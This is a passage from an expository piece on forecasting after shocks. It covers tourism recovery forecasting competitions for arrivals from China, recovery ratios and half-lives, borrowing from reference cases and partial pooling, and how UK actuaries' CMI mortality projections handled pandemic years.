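Every team's severe scenario was its most accurate, and the most pessimistic team won. Its severe forecasts were too optimistic for some countries but well below actual arrivals for Finland and Bulgaria. The teams' best models scored between 1.00 and 1.18 when they forecast 2019, so the baseline models were not the main problem.

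All three teams had their largest errors in the same seven destinations: Singapore, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Thailand, Malaysia and Mauritius. Several kept their borders closed or nearly closed for much of 2021, so the teams were probably wrong about when recovery would begin rather than its speed. The clearest case is Singapore, whose travel controls Liu and colleagues classed among the mildest. They gave it the highest recovery ratio of the 20 destinations, 77 per cent in the medium scenario. But Kourentzes and colleagues note that Singapore had closed its borders to short-term visitors in March 2020, with exceptions for a few countries.

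The competition rules made the forecasts look more accurate than they would have been in practice. The organisers judged each team by its most accurate scenario, but an airline in late 2020 had to choose one without knowing the outcome. If it had relied on the medium scenario, its errors would have been 60 to 80 per cent larger than the official scores. The teams also attached no probabilities to their scenarios, so nobody could tell afterwards whether they had been overconfident. Song and colleagues recommended that future work include interval forecasts.

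### A forecast in three stages

The journal and the International Institute of Forecasters held the second competition in 2023, after China had lifted its restrictions on foreign travel. Recovery had begun by then, so the main questions were how far and how fast it would go. Teams had to forecast monthly arrivals from mainland China in 20 destinations from August 2023 to July 2024, according to the institute's call for entries, *Tourism Forecasting Competition amid COVID-19 Round II*. The organisers supplied arrivals data up to February 2023, and teams could also use any other public data available by the 31 July deadline. The forecasts were therefore ex ante and reached up to 17 months beyond the supplied arrivals data.

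*Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement* (Li and Ruan, 2026) describes the entry that won the competition for point forecasts. The entry has separate stages for the end level, the starting point and the path between them.

To estimate the end level, they first projected arrivals as if there had been no pandemic. They tested 17 models on data from 2018 and 2019, dropped the four least accurate and combined the rest. They then multiplied each destination's projection for July 2024 by a recovery ratio, which ranged from 0.60 for Taiwan to 1.0 for Mexico. They set these ratios from scores for entry policy, distance and progress so far, calibrated on three destinations.

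Li and Ruan's baseline leaves out three years of growth that a full no-shock projection would include. The models used data up to 2019 to forecast 2020 and 2021, and Li and Ruan used these forecasts as the baseline for 2023 and 2024. In the earlier example of 4 per cent growth a year from 100 in 2019, the July 2024 baseline would be about 108 instead of 122. A recovery ratio of 0.8 would then give 87 per cent of the 2019 level instead of 97 per cent. Applying these ratios to an ordinary trend projection would give much higher forecasts.

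For the starting point, they estimated arrivals from February to June 2023 from two indicators:

- The search indicator added up how often people had looked for terms such as "Canada visa" on Baidu, China's main search engine. They kept only terms whose search volume had a correlation of at least 0.6 with arrivals, and used searches from the month before, which had the closest relation to arrivals.
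- The flight indicator took the latest known arrivals and scaled them up by the growth in the number of direct flights since then.

Where both were available, they averaged the two estimates. The search estimates later proved more accurate, with an average MASE of 1.62 against 2.79 for the flight estimates. Airlines had restored flights faster than passengers filled them. In the Maldives, the flight estimate had a MASE of 11.3 and the search estimate 1.5, so averaging them gave a much worse starting point than the search estimate alone.

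To build the path, they removed the seasonal pattern from the starting and end values, joined the two with a curve, and multiplied the curve by the pre-2020 seasonal factors. Suppose the no-shock forecast for July 2024 is 120,000 visitors, the recovery ratio is 0.8, and July is usually 20 per cent above the underlying level. The end value is 96,000, or 80,000 after seasonal adjustment. If the seasonally adjusted start in June 2023 is 30,000, a straight line covering one-fourteenth of the distance each month reaches about 51,400 in December. If December is usually 10 per cent below the underlying level, the forecast for that month is about 46,300.

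They averaged three such curves:

- The linear curve is the straight line in the example.
- The quadratic curve is the best fit to the 18 months from January 2022 to June 2023 and the end value, which counts as much as all 18 months together. Li and Ruan chose it to represent a recovery that starts slowly and then speeds up.
- The logistic curve is the best fit to five points: actual arrivals in January 2022, the starting value, and the no-shock forecasts for December 2023, July 2024 and December 2024.

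By this description, the logistic curve rises toward the full no-shock level and does not use the recovery ratio. The average of the three curves therefore shows more recovery than the ratios do. Canada's ratio is 0.65, but if the logistic curve reaches the no-shock level by July 2024, the average ends at about 0.77.

### How the winning forecast did

The table gives the MASE of the winning entry and the organisers' four benchmarks, using figures from Li and Ruan. The medians are calculated from their results for each destination.

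| Method | Mean over 20 destinations | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 2.15 | 1.38 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, an autoregressive model with a seasonal pattern | 2.42 | 2.66 |
| No change | 2.49 | 2.82 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.82 | 2.78 |
| Same month of the previous year | 3.18 | 3.32 |

The winning entry's mean error was only 11 per cent lower than the best benchmark's, but in the typical destination its error was about half as large. Three very large errors explain most of this gap: Taiwan (7.85), Cambodia (5.05) and Hawaii (4.79). The no-change forecast's errors were between 0.35 and 0.55 in all three, because arrivals from China had hardly recovered. Li and Ruan knew that China had suspended individual travel permits for Taiwan in 2019 and had not restored them. They gave Taiwan the lowest possible score for policy, but even their lowest ratio implied a substantial recovery.

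Their text says the method was the most accurate in 14 destinations, but their table shows 13. The text lists six exceptions and leaves out Cambodia, where the no-change forecast was about ten times as accurate as the method.

The benchmarks were also easy to beat in most places, because they extended data from a time when few Chinese tourists were travelling and so largely assumed that the recovery would not continue. Removing the recovery ratios from the winning method is a better test of their value. Li and Ruan found that without the ratios, the mean MASE rose from 2.25 to 3.68 and the forecasts were worse in 15 of the 20 destinations. (Their paper gives the full method's score as both 2.15 and 2.25, in different comparisons.) Assuming an incomplete recovery therefore worked much better than assuming a full one.

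The ratios were too similar across destinations. Chinese travellers returned to nearby places faster than the ratios allowed, so the forecasts were too low for Hong Kong, Macao, Japan and South Korea. The method would have done better in East Asia without the ratios. The forecasts were generally too high for Europe and North America. Li and Ruan suggest that visa restrictions, missing flights and weak demand for long journeys held back travel to the West. They had allowed for all of these, but not enough. The forecasts were also too high for Thailand and Cambodia, perhaps because of safety concerns, so distance does not explain all the errors.

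### Which curve was best

Li and Ruan also scored the three curves separately.

| MASE | Linear | Quadratic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over 20 destinations | 2.32 | 1.99 | 2.81 |
| Mean weighted by number of arrivals | 2.17 | 2.18 | 1.49 |
| Hong Kong | 3.72 | 4.03 | 1.18 |
| Indonesia | 6.49 | 2.74 | 1.56 |
| Taiwan | 6.67 | 5.20 | 13.14 |

The quadratic curve did best when every destination counted equally. When destinations were weighted by arrivals, the logistic curve was clearly ahead, mainly because it did well in Hong Kong, which receives far more visitors from the mainland than any other destination on the list. The linear curve was the most accurate in eight destinations, the quadratic in seven and the logistic in five.

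These scores are weak evidence about the true shape of the recovery, because the logistic curve had a higher end level than the other two curves as well as a different shape. It did well in Hong Kong, where the recovery was stronger than expected, and very badly in Taiwan, where there was almost none. A higher end level would explain both results whatever the shape. To compare the shapes fairly, Li and Ruan would have had to give all three curves the same end level.

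As in the earlier example of combining forecasts, the average fell between the best and worst choices. At 2.25, it was better than the linear or logistic curve alone but worse than the quadratic.

### Why the intervals were too narrow

Li and Ruan also submitted 80 per cent prediction intervals, which came third in a separate track of the competition. Across the 20 destinations, the intervals contained only 126 of 240 monthly outcomes (52.5 per cent). Coverage was 92 per cent in Mexico, Australia and Austria, and zero in Hong Kong and Turkey.

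The method's intervals leave out most of the uncertainty. Their upper and lower limits for July 2024 are averages of the limits from 12 of the no-shock models, and the recovery curves join each limit to the same starting value. The intervals therefore reflect how uncertain arrivals would have been without a pandemic, while the method treats the recovery ratio, the starting value and the path as known. The intervals are also narrowest in the first months, although the estimates for early 2023 had an average MASE of 1.74.

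Ignoring uncertainty in the recovery ratio can make a forecast interval much too narrow. Suppose the baseline is 100 with a standard error of 8, and the recovery ratio is 0.8. If the ratio is certain, the 80 per cent interval runs from about 72 to 88. If the ratio has a standard error of 0.1, the interval should run from about 65 to 95, and the narrower interval will contain only about 51 per cent of outcomes. The standard error of 0.1 is invented, but it is modest compared with the misses in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and it is enough to produce coverage as low as the winning team's.

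### The other entries

Twenty-four teams took part. Song, Li and Wu (2026), in *A review of the second tourism forecasting competition for post-pandemic recovery*, conclude that combined forecasts were generally more accurate than single models and that adding explanatory indicators helped. The search data in the winning entry fit the second conclusion, but its flight data show that an indicator can lose its usual relation to the series after a shock.

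*Forecasting Chinese Outbound Tourism Recovery*, another entry, relied on expert judgement throughout and had no explicit end level, half-life or path. Ten statistical models first produced forecasts for each destination. Five senior researchers then looked at the models' past accuracy and charts of their forecasts, and each picked the models they found plausible. The team averaged the forecasts from every model that at least one researcher had picked. Finally, 129 people from travel agencies, other tourism businesses, universities and government adjusted the results, using information on visas, flights and recent arrivals.

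The paper reports a mean MASE of 1.25 for this method, far below the winner's 2.15. The benchmark scores in the two papers are identical, so both teams seem to have used the same outcomes and scaling. If both figures describe the submitted forecasts, it is hard to see why the entry with the larger error won. The published method may differ from the submitted one, but neither paper explains the discrepancy. Until someone explains it, the 1.25 is weaker evidence than a confirmed competition score.

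The whole difference comes from four destinations.

| MASE | Li and Ruan | Expert-based entry |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 7.85 | 0.18 |
| Cambodia | 5.05 | 0.63 |
| Hawaii | 4.79 | 0.45 |
| Indonesia | 3.14 | 0.31 |
| Mean of the other 16 | 1.38 | 1.46 |

In each of these four, the no-change forecast also beat the winning entry by a wide margin. If the expert-based forecasts are the ones submitted in July 2023, the experts mainly helped by recognising where Chinese tourists would not return soon. They expected about 29,000 arrivals in Taiwan in August 2023 and 49,000 the following July. For Hawaii, they expected only 1,700 and 3,700 in the same months. Their forecasts for Japan were much less successful, with a MASE of 3.17 compared with 0.84 for the winning entry.

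## The risk of relying on a few well-documented cases

Recovery ratios and half-lives have to come from somewhere, and in the first year after a shock they rarely come from the series being forecast. Forecasters take them from cases that have recovered further or left better records. Li and Ruan derived the ratios for 17 destinations from assumptions about three others, and actuaries have applied UK mortality settings to countries with thinner data. The reasoning has four steps:

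- The target series has too little data of its own to show where it is heading.
- Some other cases are well recorded.
- Those cases resemble the target in whatever governs the recovery.
- Their recovery is therefore a guide to the target's.

### Where the argument can fail

Data are scarce at first, but in the earlier example twelve months of figures were usually enough to tell a full recovery from a partial one. Each month of new data weakens the case for using a borrowed ratio, so one borrowed in month three should be revised by month twelve.

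Well-recorded cases are often unusual. Suppose ten regions fall to 40 per cent of normal and eventually recover fully, with the shortfall halving every three months in five regions and every twelve months in the other five. After a year, the fast regions are at 96 per cent of normal and the slow ones at 70. A forecaster who learns only from the nearly complete recoveries will assume a half-life of three months for every region, when the average is 7.5 months.

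Resemblance between cases is the hardest step to check, because two cases can match closely in early data and then diverge without warning. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2021), in *Modeling and forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic time-series data*, multiplied the European Union's daily COVID-19 cases by 1.5, delayed them by eight days and adjusted for population. The result matched the US curve until the start of May 2020. The United States then had a summer wave that the European Union avoided, and by early November it had recorded about 80,000 more deaths than the European pattern implied.

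Cases with a shared cause also contain less information than the same number of independent cases. Twenty destinations recovering from one pandemic, for example, depend on the same airlines and travellers, so their outcomes are correlated. If the outcomes of *n* cases have a correlation of *c* with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, three cases are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and twenty to only 1.9.

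### Borrowing the size of a shock

Lin and Eck (2020) formalized the argument in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*. They estimate how far earlier shocks moved a series away from its forecast, average those effects, and add the average to the new forecast. In their basic model, this lowers the expected squared error whenever the variance of that average is smaller than the square of the mean shock. The adjustment therefore helps when past shocks were large and similar to one another. In simulations with a mean shock of about 52, the adjustment clearly improved the forecasts when the shocks had a standard deviation of 25 or less, but not reliably when it was 50 or more.

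Lin and Eck's real example is the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips on Monday 9 March 2020. Over the weekend, Russia and the oil exporters' group OPEC had begun a price war, and several US states had declared emergencies over the coronavirus. Lin and Eck used five earlier shocks to the same share: one in March 2008, three in September 2008, and one in November 2014. They estimated that these shocks lowered the price by $0.92, $7.06, $5.78, $6.40 and $4.21, an average of $4.87. The forecast for 9 March was $9.87 too high without an adjustment and still $5.32 to $5.81 too high with one, depending on how they weighted the five cases.

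The condition for borrowing from past cases was easily met, since the estimated variance of their simple average was 0.42 and the squared mean was about 24. But a weighted average of past cases cannot exceed the largest of them, and the shock of March 2020 was the largest in the share's history. Even a forecast based only on the worst of the five past cases would have been about $3 too high.

Lin and Eck then treated the weekend as two shocks. They estimated the effect of the oil-supply shock from the 2014 case and that of the demand shock from the four 2008 cases, and added the two. That cut the error to between $0.41 and $1.46. This reading of the events is sensible, but they tested it on a day whose outcome they already knew, and the entire supply effect comes from one case.

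### Three anchors for twenty destinations

Li and Ruan's calibration is simple enough to redo by hand. They scored each destination from 1 to 5 on entry policy, closeness to China and progress so far, and averaged the three scores. They then assigned recovery ratios to three destinations: 0.65 to Canada (average score 2.0), 1.00 to Mexico (3.67) and 0.85 to Hong Kong (4.33). A line fitted to these points gave them the formula for the rest:

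recovery ratio = 0.45 + 0.10 × average score

Least squares on the three points gives about 0.47 + 0.11 × score, which raises the ratio for a score of 3.0 from 0.75 to 0.80. Leaving out one anchor at a time makes a much bigger difference.

| Anchors used | Slope | Ratio at score 2.0 | Ratio at score 3.0 | Ratio at score 4.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published line | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| All three, refitted | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
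| Without Mexico | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Without Hong Kong | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Without Canada | −0.23 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.85 |

Australia, Hawaii and Turkey all score 3.0, so they share the same forecast, which is 74, 86 or 115 per cent of no-shock arrivals depending on which anchor is left out. Without Canada, the slope changes sign, and easier entry and shorter distances would go with a weaker recovery.

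The formula also assumes that policy, distance and progress matter equally. Li and Ruan could not have estimated separate weights, because that would have meant estimating four numbers (three weights and an intercept) from three anchor cases.

The anchor ratios for July 2024 were also judgments, which Li and Ruan made a year earlier. For Canada, they cite strict visa rules, missing flights and distance, which are largely what the scores measure, so the line partly shows how consistent their judgments were with one another. They give an observed figure only for Mexico, where arrivals from China had recovered to 85 per cent of their pre-pandemic level by December 2022. China was only just lifting its travel restrictions then, so Mexico was hardly a typical destination. Hong Kong was one of the cases meant to guide the others, but its ratio turned out too low.

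Some published ratios do not follow the formula. It gives Taiwan 0.68 and Thailand 0.85, but Li and Ruan used 0.60 and 0.80. They kept Mexico's assigned ratio of 1.00, although the formula gives 0.82. The Maldives' three scores average 4.0, but the paper lists 3.7. These differences are small, and lowering Taiwan's ratio was a good decision. But the differences are hard to reconcile with the statement that the procedure relies on measurable factors "rather than subjective judgment". The paper's list of limitations describes the ratios more accurately as "heuristically assigned".

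### Leverage and anchoring

Canada has such a large effect on the line because it is far from the other two anchors. Statisticians measure this effect by leverage, the amount by which the fitted value at a point moves when the observation there moves by one unit. Canada's leverage is 0.95, Hong Kong's 0.68 and Mexico's 0.37. If Li and Ruan had assigned Canada 0.75 instead of 0.65, the refitted ratio would have risen by 0.095 for Canada and for the United States, Austria and the Czech Republic, which also have a score of 2.0.

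Psychological anchoring is a different problem with a similar name. People start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little, even when they know it is irrelevant. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen the 10 and 45 among those who had seen the 65.

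Leverage in a fitted line and anchoring in a forecaster's judgment can occur separately, but both could affect a recovery ratio. An analyst who has just read that Mexico is at 85 per cent may settle on too high a figure for Chile, and that figure may then have high leverage in a regression. Adding cases reduces leverage but does little about anchoring, since every analyst may have seen the same headline figure. Asking analysts for their estimates before showing them anyone else's protects better against anchoring, but Delphi surveys usually do this only in the first round.

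### Earlier crises as guides in 2020

In 2020, forecasters had no completed COVID-19 recovery to learn from, so many turned to older crises.

For travel, the obvious precedents were the attacks of September 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003. Research that Li and Ruan review found that tourism after SARS did not recover in a straight line, and that travellers from different countries returned at very different speeds because they saw the risk differently. Those findings were a good reason not to rely on a single recovery ratio. But the precedents were a poor guide to duration, because neither crisis had closed most of the world's borders. Li and Ruan cite a 2021 study which warned that tourism would take longer to recover than the expected average of ten months. Australia reopened its borders more than 22 months after closing them.

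Some economists used the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 as a reference for deaths and output. Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020), in *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, estimated that it killed 40 million people, or 2.1 per cent of the world's population. The same share of today's population would be 150 million. They estimated the resulting loss at 6 per cent of GDP and 8 per cent of consumption in the typical country, and offered these figures as "plausible upper bounds" for COVID-19.

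The upper bound of 150 million deaths was safe but not very informative. The WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, about a tenth as many. The fall in output came much closer to its bound of 6 per cent. Doornik and colleagues record that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast in January that world output would grow by 3.3 per cent in 2020, in April that it would fall by 3 per cent, and in October that it would fall by 4.4 per cent. It eventually fell by about 3 per cent. If output had fallen in proportion to deaths, as the comparison with 1918 might suggest, the loss would have been only 0.6 per cent. Lockdowns and caution had broken the link between deaths and output. Individual countries could also lose more than 6 per cent. In October the IMF expected Argentina's output to fall by 11.8 per cent.

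The 1918 figures are uncertain. Barro and colleagues had to separate the effects of influenza from those of the First World War. After the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility drew on their research for its own scenario, the think tank Policy Research in Macroeconomics disputed the 6 per cent figure for Europe and North America. The world death rate also depends heavily on India, which accounted for 16.7 million of the 40 million deaths, compared with 550,000 in the United States, according to *Social and Economic Impacts of the 1918 Influenza Epidemic* (2020), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

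The financial crisis of 2008 was more recent and much better recorded. In *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020) used the data available at the end of April 2020 to forecast US GDP up to the end of 2022. Each of their models predicts quarterly GDP from a single monthly indicator. Most of those using industrial production put growth in the first quarter of 2020 at an annual rate of about −1.5 per cent, while the first official figure was −4.8 per cent. Nearly all of these models forecast that GDP would return to its pre-pandemic level during 2021.

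Foroni and colleagues doubted such a quick recovery because the same models had generally predicted too quick a recovery after 2008. They ran the models as if it were autumn 2008, recorded the errors up to mid-2013, and adjusted the 2020 forecasts by similar amounts. This is a form of intercept correction that uses errors from another crisis instead of the previous month's error. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate for the first quarter of 2020. For later quarters, they showed a much slower recovery and a lasting loss of output.

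US GDP returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2021, so the adjustment made the forecasts of the recovery worse. This is only limited evidence for the unadjusted models, which had missed most of the second-quarter collapse. Foroni and colleagues had chosen 2008 because the shocks were similar in size and uncertainty rose sharply both times. They also noted that the 2020 crisis had a different trigger, healthier financial conditions, and a faster and stronger policy response. Those differences probably explain much of the quick recovery. They acknowledged that they could not test the correction on an earlier crisis, because only the Great Depression was comparable in size and the economy had changed too much since then. They could check it only against the first quarter of 2020, before the recovery they were trying to forecast.

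China's first wave was the only nearly complete COVID-19 epidemic that forecasters could study in spring 2020. Castle, Doornik and Hendry had been publishing short-term forecasts of cases and deaths for many countries since 20 March. They added four scenarios based on China's experience to allow for the slowdown that simple extrapolation would miss. About two thirds of China's confirmed cases had come after the peak, and daily deaths had risen and fallen along nearly straight lines. A country that followed the same pattern and had 100,000 confirmed cases by its peak would end up with 300,000.

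Many countries had further waves, and the peaks in Europe, the United States and Latin America came at different times, so a scenario with a single wave could not have described the whole epidemic. Castle and colleagues limited the risk by using such scenarios only for forecasts of the coming days, only after they had detected a slowdown in the country itself, and with an automatic procedure that chose the mix of scenarios closest to that country's data. Doornik and colleagues later compared their week-ahead forecasts for US states with those of other teams. Their forecasts did very well for deaths and about average for cases, but the team did not score the China scenarios separately. When other groups forecast several months ahead, the outcomes fell far outside their forecast intervals.

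### Choosing the reference class

Reference-class forecasting is an attempt to borrow from past cases systematically. Kahneman and Tversky proposed it for planners who look only at the details of their own project. The forecaster picks a class of similar past cases, collects the full range of their outcomes, and starts from the middle of that range. Specific information about the target can then justify a limited adjustment. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed the idea into a method for estimating the cost of railways and roads, where planners can draw on many completed projects.

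After a rare shock, forecasters have few completed cases to draw on, and the shock belongs to several reference classes at once. For an airline, COVID-19 was an epidemic, a recession and a closure of borders. Each class has a different record, and forecasters cannot tell from those records which class is right.

In a small example in *postshock*, Wang and Eck (2026) extended Lin and Eck's method to forecast the volatility of IYG, a fund of US financial shares, on the day after the US election of November 2016. They measured volatility as the squared daily return, in thousandths. The unadjusted forecast was 0.07, and the outcome was 1.75.

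| Earlier cases used | Weighted by similarity | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| The 2012 US election and two Brexit episodes | 1.52 | 1.31 |
| The US elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| All three elections and three Brexit episodes | 0.78 | 0.90 |

A forecaster who treated the event as an ordinary election would have expected less than a third of the actual volatility, while one who treated it as a political upset like Brexit would have come close. But nobody knew before the votes were counted which class it would belong to, and one day's squared return is a very noisy measure of volatility. Wang and Eck use the example to show that the forecast is sensitive to the choice of set, and they do not rank the three sets.

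The choice of cases mattered more here than the choice of weights. The method sets the weights by matching market conditions before each event. They improved the forecast for the first set of cases and worsened it for the other two. The ConocoPhillips results are also inconclusive, with similarity weights doing slightly worse than equal weights in Lin and Eck's version and slightly better in Wang and Eck's. Wang and Eck point out that cases can match closely on the measured features even when the shocks work in different ways.

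Narrowing a reference class makes its cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. Forecasters face the same trade-off when they decide how much pre-break data to keep, but in that case they can at least estimate the size of the break. Nobody can estimate how far a new kind of shock differs from earlier ones until its effects appear.

### Leaving out one case at a time

The simplest check is to leave out each case in turn and predict it from the others. For Li and Ruan's three anchors, a line through the other two cases' scores and ratios misses Mexico by 0.21, Hong Kong by 0.29 and Canada by 0.73, an average miss of 0.41. Ignoring the scores and averaging the other two ratios reduces the average miss to 0.18, so the anchors provide no evidence that the scores help. The ratios did improve the travel forecasts overall, but much of that gain may have come from assuming a recovery of roughly three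 quarters nearly everywhere.

Lin and Eck recommend the same check for deciding whether to borrow at all. The results look encouraging for the simple average of their five ConocoPhillips shocks. For each shock, the average of the other four misses by $2.31 on average, compared with $4.87 for assuming no shock, and it is closer in four cases out of five. The largest of these misses is $4.94, but the actual miss in March 2020 was $5.32.

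Leaving cases out shows how well the old cases predict one another, which is only relevant if the new case comes from the same population. The check is also less reliable when the cases are related, and three of these five fell in the same month. Lin and Eck tested whether those three were independent and then assumed they were. In their simulations, more cases led to more reliable decisions about whether to borrow, but did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

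### Partial pooling

Forecasters do not have to choose between the target's own data and the average of other cases. Partial pooling combines them, with a weight that depends on how reliable each one is:

weight on own data = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance of the own estimate)

Suppose recovery ratios at other destinations average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The target's first months give an estimate of 0.95, with a standard error of 0.15. The weight on the target's own data is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0225), or 0.31, and the pooled ratio is 0.85. If later data give the same estimate with a standard error of 0.05, the weight rises to 0.80 and the pooled ratio to 0.92. The other destinations count for less as the target's estimate becomes more precise, so forecasters don't have to decide when to drop them.

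Research that Wang and Eck review finds that pooling can improve forecasts for groups of short series, and supports it when the gain in precision outweighs the differences between the cases. With very few cases, however, forecasters cannot tell how large those differences are. The three anchor ratios have a standard deviation of 0.18. Even if they were observed outcomes from a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.09 to 1.1. Across that interval, the weight on the target's first months in the example ranges from 0.27 to 0.98. Forecasters with only three cases therefore have to choose the weight largely by judgment, and should at least show results for a high and a low value.

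Pooling also cannot correct an error that all the cases share. If every neighbouring destination reopened early and the target is still closed, pooling moves the target's forecast in the wrong direction.

### Wider intervals and scheduled updates

An interval based on three cases should be very wide. If the anchor ratios were real outcomes and the next destination came from the same normal distribution, the 80 per cent interval for its ratio would run from 0.45 to 1.22. For a destination that scores 3.0, the fitted line gives an even wider interval, from about 0.2 to 1.4, because estimating a slope leaves less information about the size of the errors. Planners may find such ranges useless, but narrower ones would need evidence beyond the three cases. Even the first range would probably have been too high for Hawaii, where Li and Ruan's forecasts averaged about three times the actual arrivals.

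Updating the forecast is therefore more useful than refining the first estimate. Wang and Eck suggest changing the weights on earlier cases as new figures for the target arrive, and Li and Ruan suggest doing the same for recovery ratios. Forecasters should fix the dates and the rule for updates in advance, for example by recalculating the pooled ratio every quarter. Otherwise they may stay too close to their published figure, or revise it only when the news is bad. Some events should trigger an immediate revision, such as a government announcing that its borders will stay closed for another six months, because the old start date is then wrong.

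## Mortality projections: from ignored years to a half-life

A pension scheme that pays an income for life has to estimate how long its members will live, even during a pandemic. Many UK schemes and insurers use the projections model of the Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), the actuaries' research body. The CMI updates the model about once a year and names each version after its last year of data, so CMI_2019 uses data up to 2019. After 2020, the CMI first ignored data from the pandemic years, then gave partial weight to the later ones, and finally modelled the pandemic as a temporary effect with a half-life.

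Actuaries usually quote the results as cohort life expectancy, the average number of years people of a given age have left to live, allowing for expected changes in death rates over their lifetimes. Period life expectancy uses the death rates of a single year, so it falls when deaths rise sharply that year, even if nobody expects the rise to recur.

### How the model projects death rates

The model projects mortality improvements, the yearly percentage falls in death rates at each age. If 100 of every 1,000 men aged 85 die in one year and 98 in the next, the improvement is 2 per cent. The projection starts from the current rate of improvement, which the model estimates from data for England and Wales, and moves gradually to a long-term rate. Users choose the long-term rate. The CMI uses 1.5 per cent a year in its illustrations but does not recommend it.

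To estimate the current rate, the model splits the logarithm of the death rate *m* at age *x* in year *t* into four terms, which Daneel (2024), in *CMI projections model post-pandemic*, sets out:

log m(x, t) = α(x) + β(x) × (t − average year) + κ(t) + γ(t − x)

- α(x) is the usual level of mortality at age *x*.
- β(x) is the trend at that age. A value of −0.015 means that death rates fall by about 1.5 per cent a year.
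- κ(t), the period term, raises or lowers death rates at all ages in one calendar year, as a bad influenza winter might.
- γ(t − x), the cohort term, applies to everyone born in the same year. People of one generation may share smoking habits, for example.

The fitting procedure penalises sharp bends in each term, so one unusual year normally has little effect. The current improvement at age *x* is −β(x), plus the latest fall in κ, plus the difference between the cohort terms of neighbouring birth years.

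The projection therefore depends heavily on the last years of data. Mortality in 2020 was 14 per cent higher than in 2019, according to Actuarial Post's *CMI Model shows half year drop in cohort life expectancy*. Smoothing would have turned part of that jump into an upward slope in κ, and the projection would have started from that slope. If β is −0.015, the cohort terms are equal and the smoothed κ rises by 0.02 in the final year, the current improvement is −0.5 per cent, so the model projects rising mortality at first. If the improvement rate rises linearly to 1.5 per cent over 20 years, death rates end up about 20 per cent higher than if it had been 1.5 per cent throughout.

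### Zero weight, then partial weight

For CMI_2020, the CMI added a weight for each year of data. The standard version gave 2020 a weight of zero, and CMI_2021 gave zero weight to both 2020 and 2021. This amounted to deleting those years, so the projections continued the earlier trend. In *CMI proposes significant changes to the CMI Model* (Daneel, 2025), the chair of the responsible committee explains that the aim was to avoid large revisions to life expectancy until the situation was clearer.

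The figures for 2022 were harder to dismiss because mortality was less volatile than in the two previous years but still 6 per cent above 2019. Mortality in 2019 had been at a record low, so the 2022 level was only about 1 per cent above the 2015–2019 average. Later in the period, total excess deaths also exceeded deaths from COVID-19, which suggested that something besides the virus was contributing. CMI_2022 gave the year a weight of 25 per cent. Daneel describes this as a subjective choice, based on the committee's views and its impression of the industry's. The committee planned to return to full weight over several years.

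Even a quarter weight had a large effect. *U.K. mortality projections practical implications of CMI proposals*, by the reinsurer RGA, puts life expectancy at 65 in CMI_2022 about six months, or 2.5 per cent, below pre-pandemic expectations.

The next version, CMI_2023, gave 15 per cent weight each to 2022 and 2023, and life expectancy hardly changed. Actuarial Post's *CMI consults on annual update to Mortality Projections Model* puts the effect of the proposal at one week less for men and one week more for women.

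### Why an improving year would have raised projected mortality

By September 2024, mortality for the year was on course to be about 3 per cent lower than in 2023. Yet Daneel reported that weights of 20 per cent on 2022, 2023 and 2024 would have raised projected mortality above CMI_2023. According to an analysis by the consultancy LCP, reported in Actuarial Post's *Mortality models creaking from strain of pandemic disruption*, any plausible outcome for 2024 would have lowered projected life expectancy unless the CMI changed the model's structure or reduced the weights again.

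A simple weighted average can reproduce the problem. Suppose the pre-pandemic data imply a mortality level of 100 and have the same total weight as one full-weight year. Suppose also that mortality is 105 in both 2022 and 2023, then falls to 102 in 2024.

| Weights | Estimated level |
|---|---|
| 15% on 2022 and 2023 | 101.2 |
| 15% on 2022, 2023 and 2024 | 101.2 |
| 20% on 2022, 2023 and 2024 | 101.5 |
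| 10% on 2022, 2023 and 2024 | 100.9 |

The 2024 figure is better than 2023's but still above the previous estimate of 101.2, so including it cannot lower the estimate. Higher weights on 2022 and 2023 then raise it. The committee could have lowered the estimate only by cutting the weights, even though the data were becoming more normal and it had intended to raise them. The real model also fits trends and ages, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

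Hunt (2024), in *The challenge of forecasting post-pandemic mortality in the Netherlands and UK*, points out that a model that excludes 2020 and 2021 but includes the later years unadjusted often projects the current excess mortality indefinitely. Without the peak, the data contain a step up between 2019 and 2022 but no sign that mortality was falling from a much higher level.

### A temporary effect on top of the trend

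CMI_2024 restored full weight to every year. It splits mortality into an underlying part, which follows the age, period and cohort terms, and an overlay for the temporary effect of the pandemic. The overlay starts in 2020 and fades by the half-life formula used earlier for recoveries. The model estimates the size of the 2020 jump and the underlying trend together. Users choose the half-life, which is one year in the standard version.

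The consultancy Barnett Waddingham, which helped the CMI with the analysis, puts the overlay in the proposed version at about 12 per cent in 2020, 6 per cent in 2021 and less than 1 per cent by 2024. The table applies other half-lives to the same 12 per cent, although the model would re-estimate the 2020 figure for each half-life.

| Half-life | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
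| 9 months | 12% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 12% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 1.75 years | 12% | 8.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 2.4 years | 12% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% |

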